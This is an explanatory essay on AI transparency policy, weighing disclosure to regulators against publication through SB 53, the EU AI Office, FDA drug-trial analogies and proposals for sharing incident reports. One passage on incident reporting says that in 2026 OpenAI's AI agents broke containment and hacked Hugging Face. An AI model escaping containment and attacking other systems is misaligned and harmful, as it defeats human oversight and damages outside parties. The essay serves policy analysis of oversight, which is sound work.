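# AI transparency: what disclosure to regulators can and cannot give the public

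## What AI companies disclose, and to whom

AI transparency is the access that people outside an AI company have to information about the company and its systems. Nearly all of this information starts inside the company, including what data went into a model, how the model did in safety tests, what staff use it for, and what went wrong recently. The company publishes some of it, gives some to a public authority that may keep it confidential, and keeps the rest to itself.

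Until recently, AI companies decided almost entirely by themselves what to disclose and to whom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish certain documents and file others with the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, gained enforcement powers in August 2026.

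Before these laws, AI companies disclosed rather little. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data and 15% for openness about downstream impact (how people use the models and with what effects). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the expert report, and lawmakers drew on it for SB 53.

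### Disclosure and explanation

People also use the word "transparency" to mean working out how a model computes its answers, which specialists call explainability. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) treats explainability as extracting explanations from a model, for instance by highlighting the parts of an input that most affected the output. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, while explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision.

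When a bank's AI system turns down a loan, explaining the refusal means finding what in the application and the model produced it. Disclosure means sharing records of which model the bank used, what tests for bias the developer ran, what they showed, and whether the bank saw the results. A developer can understand its model rather well without disclosing anything, or publish every test it ran on a model that its own engineers still don't fully understand. The difference matters a great deal to lawmakers, because a law can make a company hand over records it has but not an explanation that nobody has found.

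Releasing a model's weights and documenting a system internally can both be mistaken for transparency, but they are only related to it. Some developers release the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Bommasani and colleagues note that these developers tend to disclose more, but releasing weights does not oblige them to describe the training data or the safety tests. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out that a company may document a system completely and show outsiders none of that documentation, and that what it does publish may leave out details contained in its internal files.

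### The documents

Most of the new rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many products with other names. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

When a developer releases such a model, it usually publishes a model card or a system card. A model card describes how the developer built and tested the model, what the tests found, and what uses the developer intends. A system card, strictly speaking, covers the whole product, including the filters, outside software and user interface around the model. This wider scope matters because components can behave differently when connected. In practice the distinction is loose, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,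 2026) uses the term "model system cards".

A safety framework states a company's general policy on which severe risks it tests for, what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and who inside the company decides. Frameworks also contain promises about disclosure, and what a company promises the public can differ widely from what it promises governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 75% for its written commitment to publish risk assessments, a joint top score with Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI. For commitments to share information with governments and other companies, OpenAI gets 10%, because its framework mentions such cooperation without specifying what it would share, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 get 90%.

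An incident report describes one event after something has gone wrong. Medicine and aviation have long had systems for collecting these reports, so that investigators can see patterns that no single hospital or airline would notice. AI has the beginnings of such a system. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. GovAI adds that the public has heard of recent incidents only through independent research and through announcements by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI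 Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

Some filings have no public version. Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, large developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

### The readers

The developer, the company that trains the model, writes nearly all of these documents. The readers include other businesses that build products on the model and want to know its weaknesses before their customers encounter them. They also include regulators, which are public authorities with legal powers over the developer.

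Outside assessors test a company's models or review its evidence. Some are government institutes and others are private groups, and many work by invitation. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 the evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because all four gave it access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

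Academic researchers, journalists and campaigners work largely from public material. Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, reporters and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, especially since governments have limited resources to look for it. They conclude that policy should often put public disclosure first.

AI affects both its users and people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's software ranks, or a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody can meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use. A driver, by contrast, can reduce his own risk by fastening a seat belt. NIST's definition of transparency covers people who interact with an AI system without knowing it, but it does not cover the many people who are affected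 without interacting with one.

Researchers, customers, investors and policymakers need different information from AI companies. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of benchmark scores, which may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. The technical reports on some well-known models also run past 50 dense pages, a length that suits AI researchers and hardly anyone else.

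The best evidence on who the current documents reach comes from Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, who surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. The three groups wanted much the same things, above all accurate answers and protection of their private data. They differed in what they thought they were getting:

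| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits of the AI tool they used were available. The researchers recruited most of the users and builders through a paid survey website, and most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so the figures do not represent the general population. If anything, they probably overstate how well the documents inform the public, since people who answer online surveys about AI are likely to know more about it than most people do. People who never use AI were not in the sample.

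### One test result, three audiences

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide an untrained person through the hard steps of making a dangerous pathogen.

If only the company knows that its model has a dangerous ability, it alone decides whether to hold the model back, add filters, or release it anyway. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* warned in 2025 that such a model could go on sale without the public or politicians knowing about the ability. Outsiders would also have no way to tell a careful company from a careless one. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and in the meantime it was unclear from outside whether the company had done any safety testing.

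Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can demand the documents, run its own evaluation and request corrective measures. Officials can also warn biosecurity experts, who may need months to prepare. An authority with weaker powers, or with no staff who understand the test, might just file the report. The public can't tell these cases apart, so it can't know whether the regulator has made it much safer or no safer.

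Public disclosure lets outsiders check a company's work. Transformer cites an independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's published biology tests for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. Outsiders could not have found that problem if OpenAI had disclosed the tests only in a confidential filing. Journalists could also compare published results with the company's earlier promises, and a hospital could use them to choose a different model. However, someone seeking a pathogen would also learn from published results which model to try.

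The usual answer is to give regulators more detail than the public. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that companies use internally, propose a high-level summary for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted assessors. In the pathogen case, the public might read that the model had crossed the company's risk threshold in biology, while the regulator received the test questions and answers. This avoids most of the danger, but the public has to take the summary on trust unless somebody who has seen the detail is free to say whether the summary is fair.

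### A means, and to what

Publishing a bad test result makes a model safer only if someone reads the result, understands it, believes it and can act on it. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" for policy. They consider it a necessary foundation for holding companies to account, but often insufficient without a way to verify what the companies say. They add that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress.

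Critics go further and speak of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information instead of changing what they do. Bommasani and colleagues take the charge seriously. They reply that disclosure is much more likely to lead to change if it is public, because governments, the media, campaigners and academics can all use it, and that governments should decide in advance how they will use what they receive. This reply is reasonable, but it is weaker for information that goes only to a regulator, because most of those groups never see it. Bommasani and colleagues do accept that a government agency or a credible auditor is sometimes the right audience, depending on the policy's purpose.

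The California Assembly was more confident in transparency. In its analysis of SB 53, it described a "very light-touch approach" built on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". But transparency often falls short on its own, so whether a disclosure rule works depends on what supplements it.

The purpose of a disclosure rule also matters. Members of the public might want any of five things from disclosure, and a rule can provide one without the others.

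- Knowledge: what the systems do, what dangers the company has found, and who answers for them. One user in a focus group that Smith and colleagues ran asked of AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"
- Choice: enough information to refuse a product or pick a better one. This helps users, and businesses perhaps more. When the survey asked builders to choose between models, the share who wanted at least one item of governance information, such as audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. It does little for people who cannot opt out.
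- Protection: somebody prevents the harm. The public need not read anything for this to happen, and a regulator can act on evidence that it keeps to itself.
- Redress: correction or compensation after a harm. NIST notes that transparency is often necessary here. The injured person must know that an AI system was involved and must have evidence to show for it. A right to claim is a further matter, and in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs list liability and redress as a separate gap from incident reporting.
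- A say in decisions: influence over the rules, and over whether and how companies deploy these systems at all. For people who never use AI this may be the only lever there is, and it requires information that arrives before the decision does.

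## Why report to regulators when long-term effects are unknown

The information the public needs before a decision about AI may not exist yet, because long-term effects on people or society appear only after wide use or years of use. A chatbot might change how well children learn to write, or how often lonely people see their friends, and a few weeks of testing before release would show neither.

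A common argument for reporting to regulators starts from the fact that nobody can know a model's long-term effects when it is released. The developer will probably see the first signs of them, because it holds the test results, usage records and complaints, but it has reasons not to look closely or tell anyone what it finds. If the law requires developers to report to a public authority, they have to produce and keep evidence. The authority can combine evidence from many companies over many years, so more becomes known than if each company kept its own files.

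This is a good argument for medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated in a similar way since the 1960s. It is weaker for AI, mainly because a company can meet a duty to report what it knows without investigating anything.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers who don't yet know what a technology will do can go wrong whether they act or wait. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while delay may leave society open to serious harm.

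The early internet shows the harm that waiting can do. According to Bommasani and colleagues, engineers designed its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, and academics were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the machines on the network. Within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The government prosecuted the student but did not address the underlying weaknesses, which became part of the commercial internet.

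Compulsory reporting seems to let regulators act before long-term effects are known. It restricts companies less than a ban or a licence would, and it yields evidence for later decisions. According to Ziosi, California meant SB 53 to do this. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) made much the same case while disclosure was still voluntary. It argued that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and that disclosure would help policymakers judge whether they need stricter rules.

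Regulators have a lot to learn before the long-term effects of AI are known. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, say that a regulator must understand the technology, the companies that build it, the resources those companies use, and the businesses that depend on them. Without this knowledge, a regulator may target the wrong companies or choose measures that backfire. They suggest gathering it through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits, and legal protection for employees who report safety information.

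Collecting evidence can also be used to put off decisions indefinitely. From the 1950s, tobacco companies supported research organisations that called for more studies, which made the link between smoking and disease look less settled than it was. An AI company could welcome a reporting rule as a similar way to delay. Bommasani and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what to do with the findings, which also guards against this.

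### What tests before release can miss

A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that no developer could test them all. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of what users discovered later. Models solved problems better when users asked them to reason step by step, and one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction, years after the model came out. Customers also retrain models on their own data and connect them to new tools, so the system people use a year after release may differ a good deal from the one the developer tested.

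A model's effects on people are even harder to find in a test than its capabilities, because they also depend on habit, time and how many people use it. The number of users matters more than one might expect.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could borrow from the FDA, the last and largest trials before a drug's approval enrol up to 3,000 volunteers and run for one to four years. If an AI developer ran a similar trial, giving a new chatbot to 3,000 people for a year, and none of them had a serious mental health crisis, how large could the risk of one still be?

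If the chatbot causes a crisis in a fraction p of its users, the chance that none of the 3,000 people in a trial has one is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. So a trial with no cases still allows a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and much lower rates will usually go unnoticed. More generally, if a large group of n people has no cases, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

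| True rate of harm | Chance that 3,000 testers show no case | People harmed among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would most likely see no cases in the test and then go on to harm 100,000 people. It would need about 30,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This calculation also overstates how much the test can detect, because it assumes that the testers resemble the eventual users, who will include children and people who are already ill. If the harm takes three years to develop, a one-year test will miss it no matter how many people take part.

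Wide use supplies the missing numbers, but some users would have mental health crises even if they had never touched a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 1,000 has a crisis in any given year. A billion users would then have a million crises if the chatbot were harmless, and 1.1 million if it caused a crisis for an additional 1 user in 10,000. A company that only counted crises among its users could not tell from the total whether the chatbot was to blame.

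Measuring a product's long-term effects requires comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. A study would need roughly 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1 and 1.1 crises per 1,000, with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm. The groups must be similar because distress may itself lead people to use a chatbot. A developer could make them similar by choosing at random which people or regions get the product later.

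A comparison like that is possible only while many people still don't use the product. Once nearly everyone does, it is too late to measure an unexposed group. This is perhaps the best reason to require evidence early, before anyone knows which effects will matter.

### What companies know and what they avoid learning

Bommasani and colleagues take their main historical evidence about company secrecy from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", as one executive put it. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk, six months after an engineer had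 warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

These cases show that companies sometimes conceal what they know. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because both industries are notorious for it, and Bommasani and colleagues note that AI companies do not necessarily share their motives. The tobacco case also supports the argument less well than it first appears to, because independent researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. A duty to report would have done less to discover the danger than to expose companies that were denying it despite their own research.

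The oil case also weakens the claim that nobody can know long-term effects in advance, since ExxonMobil's researchers had a fairly good idea of what they would be. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to treat forecasts, simulations and comparisons with other technologies as evidence. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. So a regulator can reasonably ask a developer what it expects to happen as well as what it has seen.

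A company that avoids studying a risk is harder to catch than one that hides what it has found. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, a law review article on the FDA, gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. Merck's scientists had worried early on that the drug might affect the heart. Yet Merck did not design any of its studies for FDA approval to measure that risk, and it presented the data in its published studies in ways that obscured the danger. The decisive evidence came only when Merck wanted approval for another use of the drug and had to run new studies, in which it finally examined serious heart problems under FDA oversight. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004. By then, nearly 30,000 people had brought legal claims over heart trouble they had while taking it.

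Kapczynski explains why a company might prefer not to know whether its drug is harmful. Only the firm that holds the drug's patent profits from good news about it. Bad news helps all of its competitors at once, so no single competitor has much reason to pay for a study that might find it. In theory, lawsuits punish a company for ignoring a danger, but injured patients need evidence to win, and a company that never ran the study has left them without any.

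AI developers have similar reasons to avoid bad news. Unlike Merck, which could not watch its patients, the developer of an online chatbot can record how people use it, and so collects some evidence without trying to. But a user who drops out of college or stops seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot. To learn about that, the developer would have to follow users outside the product, which the ordinary running of its business does not require.

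### Producing knowledge and passing it on

A reporting rule can make a company tell a regulator what it already knows, or it can lead someone to find out something new. Unknown long-term effects are a reason for reporting only if the rule does the second, since nobody knows those effects yet.

Kapczynski argues that the FDA's core function is to generate and validate information about medicines, although the agency is better known for keeping dangerous drugs away from patients. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes up her point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The institute thinks the same approach could help with AI systems, which are also poorly understood.

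The FDA gets companies to do the research by controlling marketing. A company may not promote a drug for a given use until it has shown, with well-controlled studies, that the drug is safe and effective for that use. Doctors, however, may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. Kapczynski points out that this arrangement makes sense as a way of getting evidence. Drug companies, unlike doctors, can run large trials, and the rule gives them a reason to do so. The arrangement would be strange if the FDA's only aim were to protect patients, because the unapproved uses tend to be riskier.

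The company and the FDA also agree beforehand on the design of each trial and on what result will count as success, so the company cannot choose freely what to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the burden of proof lies on the company throughout. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the institute that industry therefore has an interest in educating the agency about its technology. The agency can use what it learns from each application to judge the next.

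A duty to report has none of this force on its own. The AI Now Institute observed in 2024 that AI companies had no equivalent requirement to meet before selling their products, and that the fines they faced were often small enough to be a cost of business. Without such a requirement, a developer that has never studied how its chatbot affects teenagers can truthfully report that it has no evidence of harm. The duty might even discourage research, because companies would have to report everything they found, and those reports could lead to restrictions or lawsuits.

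A developer can easily give an empty answer to a rule that only requires it to "report any evidence of psychological harm." An empty answer would be much harder to give if the rule specified the study and required the developer to file the result, whatever it is. For example, the rule could require the developer to follow a large sample of consenting users for two years, alongside a comparison group, and to file the figures by a set date.

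The FDA's experience still gives some cause for worry, because most evidence about the long-term effects of AI will have to come after release, and that is the stage at which the FDA has been weakest. The AI Now Institute finds that once a drug is on sale, the FDA has far less power and a far worse record of using it. Kapczynski cites a study of 22 drugs that the FDA approved on a fast track between 2009 and 2013, on condition that the companies carried out further studies. Three years after approval, the companies had completed only half of those studies. Vioxx fits the pattern, because Merck looked at the drug's heart risk when it needed something else from the FDA. An AI developer that often releases new models would also often need something from a regulator, if the law let the regulator withhold it.

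Reporting to regulators is useful even when long-term effects are unknown, because employees leave and companies retire models and delete old data. The AI Now Institute argues that documentation duties preserve knowledge of how developers built their systems and help investigators later. A dated filing also makes it hard for a company to claim ten years later that it did not know. Evidence of what tobacco companies knew came out mainly through litigation, decades late, and the main settlement came only in 1998.

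### Measures that stand in for long-term effects

An end point is the result a trial measures to decide whether a drug has succeeded, such as how long patients live. Because that result can take years to learn, a trial may use a surrogate end point, a quicker measurement that takes its place. The AI Now Institute gives the example of tumour size, which doctors can check well before they know whether the cancer will go into remission. Similarly, a trial of a heart drug may measure cholesterol instead of deaths.

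Surrogates save time, but they often mislead. Kapczynski cites a review of two decades of heart trials in leading medical journals. Of the trials in which a treatment improved the surrogate, fewer than a third led to a later study of patient outcomes. In half of those studies, the improvement in the surrogate did not match a real benefit to patients. Another review covered drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogate evidence over twelve years. Fewer than one in ten had a published follow-up study showing that the drug helped patients in ways they would notice. Companies often used surrogates in the follow-up studies too.

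Most of what AI developers measure before release is a stand-in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. The developer of an AI tutor, for example, can measure within a week whether pupils solve more exercises with its help, but parents care whether their children can do mathematics without it at the end of the year. Both could improve, or pupils could solve more exercises because the tutor does the hard part, and learn less. In the second case, a developer that reported only the exercise scores would be honest, but its report would mislead the regulator about whether the tutor helps pupils learn.

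Doctors have tested the link between cholesterol and heart disease for decades, though it sometimes fails. For many effects of AI the problem is worse, because nobody has established which early measurement predicts the long-term outcome. A regulator that accepts one is guessing. It should at least ask the company for its evidence that the measurement predicts the outcome, and set a date for measuring the outcome itself.

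### What a regulator can see across companies

Pooling is the most convincing part of the argument. Kapczynski describes a comparison between the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials and the versions published in journals. The FDA had 74 registered trials on file and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. Journals had published 51, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. Only one of the positive trials was unpublished. Someone who studied every published article carefully could still have concluded that antidepressants almost always beat the alternative in trials.

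The FDA had accurate information because companies had to submit their failed trials too. It can also re-examine trial records. After doctors raised concerns about the diabetes drug Avandia, FDA staff reviewed the records by hand, collected more data on hundreds of trial participants, and found several deaths that nobody had recorded. A few missed deaths in a trial can mean hundreds or thousands of deaths once a drug is in wide use, just as a test of 3,000 chatbot users can miss a rare harm that would affect many people once the chatbot is widely used.

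Publication alone would not give outsiders a regulator's power. The Cochrane group, a respected non-profit that reviews medical evidence, at first judged the flu drug Tamiflu favourably. When it asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the data behind its unpublished trials, Roche refused. Cochrane got the data after four years and a public campaign by a medical journal, and then reversed its conclusion. It recommended further research but had no way to make Roche do it. Kapczynski's point is that researchers, unlike regulators, cannot demand an answer. This is a strong reason to involve a regulator, though it does not justify leaving the public out.

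Disclosure to regulators can still leave the public uninformed. In the antidepressant case, the FDA's reviewers knew that about half the trials had failed, while doctors were reading that nearly all had succeeded. Reporting did increase what was known, as the argument implied, but the knowledge stayed mostly inside the FDA because the agency publishes only part of what it holds. Patients benefited to the extent that the agency acted well on their behalf.

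Pooling could work similarly for AI. Five developers might each find a rise in some harm among their users that is too small to rule out chance. Together, the five results might show whether the rise is real. But a regulator can combine them only if the companies measured the same thing in roughly the same way, which they are unlikely to do unless the regulator tells them to. The regulator also needs staff to read the reports. One drug company's application for one use of one drug ran to 417,000 pages, and the FDA office that reviews new drugs has more than 1,000 staff.

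Even a well-staffed regulator with perfect records would miss some effects, because they arise from many products together. Bommasani and colleagues class labour market disruption as a systemic risk, one that comes from the widespread use of AI and not only from a particular model's abilities. Suppose ten companies sell software that lets employers manage with slightly fewer junior staff. Each company's records show satisfied customers. A generation of young people can't find a first job, but this appears only in employment statistics, not in the ten companies' combined records.

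The FDA is a poor guide to regulating general-purpose models because it judges products one at a time and for stated uses, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that discrimination rooted in wider inequality may not show up in clinical trials or in the monitoring of a single device. It cites medical software that judged patients' needs by their past healthcare spending and so systematically misjudged the needs of Black patients. The AI Now Institute suggests that regulators of general-purpose models might learn more from financial regulators, who watch for dangers to the system as a whole.

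Company reports can still help regulators study slow effects across society if they include usage figures, which may be the most useful thing companies could file for this purpose. A regulator that knew how many people in each region or occupation used AI, and when they started, could compare those figures with statistics on jobs, school results or health. The FDA does something similar when it searches electronic health records for signs of harm from drugs already on sale.

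### The cost to small companies

Producing all this evidence costs money, and start-ups are less able to afford it than large companies. Perault makes this argument in *AI Model Facts* on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which advocates for start-ups under the name "Little Tech". Because the law punishes inaccurate or incomplete disclosures, a company has to spend heavily to avoid mistakes. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none and might face different requirements in each of the 50 states. Perault expects these costs to make the industry more concentrated, and would accept a disclosure mandate only where the public benefit clearly outweighs the cost to small firms.

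A venture capital firm has an obvious interest in saying this, but critics of the industry make a similar point. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that FDA requirements can leave a market to a few large companies and keep drug prices high. Anderljung and colleagues also want governments to keep the burden low for developers with fewer resources.

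Perault also raises a constitutional objection that applies even to confidential reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment limits what the government can make companies disclose, even to the government alone. Perault argues that a duty to speculate about future risks forces a company to express an opinion. This is a problem for a rule about long-term effects, because any forecast is partly opinion. A rule requiring measurements would be safer, because by Perault's account the government has more freedom to require uncontroversial facts that are not unduly burdensome to provide.

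Perault instead proposes a short public fact sheet for each base model, with details such as its release date, supported languages, benchmark scores and training data cutoff. This would cost little to produce and some customers would find it useful, but it would provide no information about long-term effects.

A better reply to the problem of cost is to exempt small companies. In 2025 Anthropic proposed that disclosure duties apply only to the largest developers, suggesting as example thresholds about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. Anthropic also has an interest here, since its proposal closely resembles what it was already doing voluntarily. But the exemption largely solves the problem, because a company with $100 million in revenue can afford the legal help it needs to comply.

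The rule of three also supports an exemption. A product that harms 1 in 10,000 of its 20,000 users will harm about two people, and no study of those users could distinguish two cases from chance. If such a company had to look for rare effects, it would spend a great deal and the regulator would learn almost nothing.

For long-term effects, though, the number of users matters more than the amount of money. Anthropic chose its thresholds with catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with biological weapons, and these risks depend mostly on how capable a model is. Slower effects depend on who uses a product and how much. A companion chatbot with ten million teenage users and forty employees could fall below both of Anthropic's example thresholds, yet a regulator would want somebody to study it.

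## Deciding what goes to regulators and what goes to the public

If a law made the developer of that companion chatbot study its teenage users, parents and schools would want to read the findings before allowing the product. They wouldn't need the underlying records, which contain teenagers' private messages. So the law could require the developer to publish the findings and let a regulator inspect the records. Splitting information this way makes many arguments over what should be public or confidential easier to resolve.

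Publication reaches people officials would not have thought to ask, such as a nurse who has seen a chatbot give the same bad advice twice, or an engineer at a rival company who knows that a particular safety test is easy to pass. It also lets people compare companies. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the example of a company that commits to an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people, rather like a randomised trial. Such a study gives better evidence than automated tests but costs more and takes longer. A competitor that reads about it may decide to match it. Publication also helps citizens judge the regulator, because they can compare its actions with the information it had.

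Confidential filing allows more detail than publication. A company can hand over the questions from a bioweapons test, disclose a security hole it hasn't fixed, or describe training methods that a competitor would copy. But outsiders can't tell what officials concluded from the filing. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, advised developers to give regulators what they did not publish.

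### What a company knows before training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to be open about their safety work. They made an exception where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they would still give the details to trusted bodies such as their own governments. Belfield asks what this promise should mean for eight kinds of information that a company has before it trains a model.

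Some of the eight are easy to decide. The public should know who will test the model, and how much time and support the testers will have. Companies already publish much of this in their system cards after training, so it is hardly a trade secret, and a company that planned to hire no outside testers would have to explain why. Security is nearly as easy. A full account of a company's locks, staff vetting and network defences would help a thief. Belfield would have the company tell the public only whether its security is good enough to keep its promises, and give the government the rest. The company's plan for monitoring the model during training could also be public, except for anything that exposed a weakness to hackers.

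Companies might also want to hide where they train a model, for fear of attack, but Belfield doubts they could do so for long. A cluster of chips that draws a gigawatt makes economic sense only for training frontier models, and satellites can see the gas turbines beside it. If secrecy did reduce the risk, Belfield would give the exact location only to governments, but a hostile state with its own satellites probably knows it already.

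The remaining items are commercially sensitive: the dates of training, the amount of computation, the data, and how capable the company expects the model to be. Competitors could use them to estimate a company's costs and guess when it will release the model. But schools and job centres could use them to prepare, and researchers could estimate the model's energy use. For all four, and for the location of the cluster, Belfield concludes only that somebody must weigh the drawbacks of disclosure against the benefits. This is fair, but it leaves legislators to do most of that weighing.

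It helps to ask how long a secret stays valuable and what the company is protecting by keeping it. A competitor would pay a good deal to know in advance when a model will finish training, but nothing to learn the date a year later. Companies say that describing their training data would help competitors, which is often true. Belfield notes an allegation that companies also fear revealing copyrighted material, because that would give its owners evidence for a lawsuit. A law has good reason to protect a dataset that a company paid to build, but much less reason to protect the company from people with a valid claim against it.

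Some of these facts are also more useful together than apart. Belfield points out that the length of training, the computation, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should be roughly in proportion, so a reader who has them all can check each against the others. Engineers often estimate training computation with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 10^12 parameters and 5 × 10^13 tokens needs about

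6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations.

If its developer declared a tenth of that, an official should ask why. The explanation might be innocent, since some models use only part of their parameters at a time, and further training after the main run adds computation. But an official who had only one of the three numbers would not notice the discrepancy, which is a good reason for at least one recipient to hold the full set when information is divided among many.

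### Choosing recipients other than the public

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell the government about their current and upcoming training runs, their models' dangerous abilities, and any harm or near miss. The government would receive all the reported information. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information about risks, harms and safeguards, not about how the company built the model. An incident report shared with them, for example, could describe what a user did with the model without describing its architecture or training data.

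Each of these recipients can do something the others can't. A government can propose further tests or warn a hospital service. A developer that learns how people got around a competitor's safeguards can immediately try the same methods on its own model. An independent virologist may understand a biology test better than any official who receives it. Kolt and colleagues would also divide information within government, so a cybersecurity agency might receive one report and a biosecurity agency another.

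Companies have understandable reasons to withhold information. Kolt and colleagues list the loss of trade secrets, damage to their reputation, lawsuits, and the fear that they will disclose while competitors do not. Under the scheme, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. Reports to competitors and experts could omit the company's name, although a reader might guess it from the tests described, and the government would still see it. Commercial plans need more care because, as Belfield notes, competition law may become a problem if a few competitors exchange them privately. It should not be a problem if a company publishes them or gives them to a government.

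Kolt and colleagues also suggest shielding companies from legal liability that arises from reporting. This could encourage candour, but a broadly worded shield might leave an injured person without a claim. A narrower one would stop a court from treating the report as an admission of fault, but would still leave the company liable for the harm itself.

This scheme does not include the general public among its recipients. Three of its ten authors were working at Google DeepMind or did the work there, which may have made them more aware of what developers fear than of what citizens want to know. Still, they ask developers to report safeguards that failed, which is uncomfortable to disclose.

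The scheme also depends on the recipients being trustworthy. Kolt and colleagues want a government body that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it, and stay independent, and they expect governments to need a lot of time and talent to build one. Without such a body, a rule that sends everything to the government confidentially withholds information from the public for little benefit. Until the body exists, lawmakers should make public whatever isn't dangerous, and be slow to accept commercial sensitivity as a reason not to.

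### What four laws require

Four laws now determine what information about frontier models goes to regulators and what goes to the public, and two of them apply in December 2026. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect a year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

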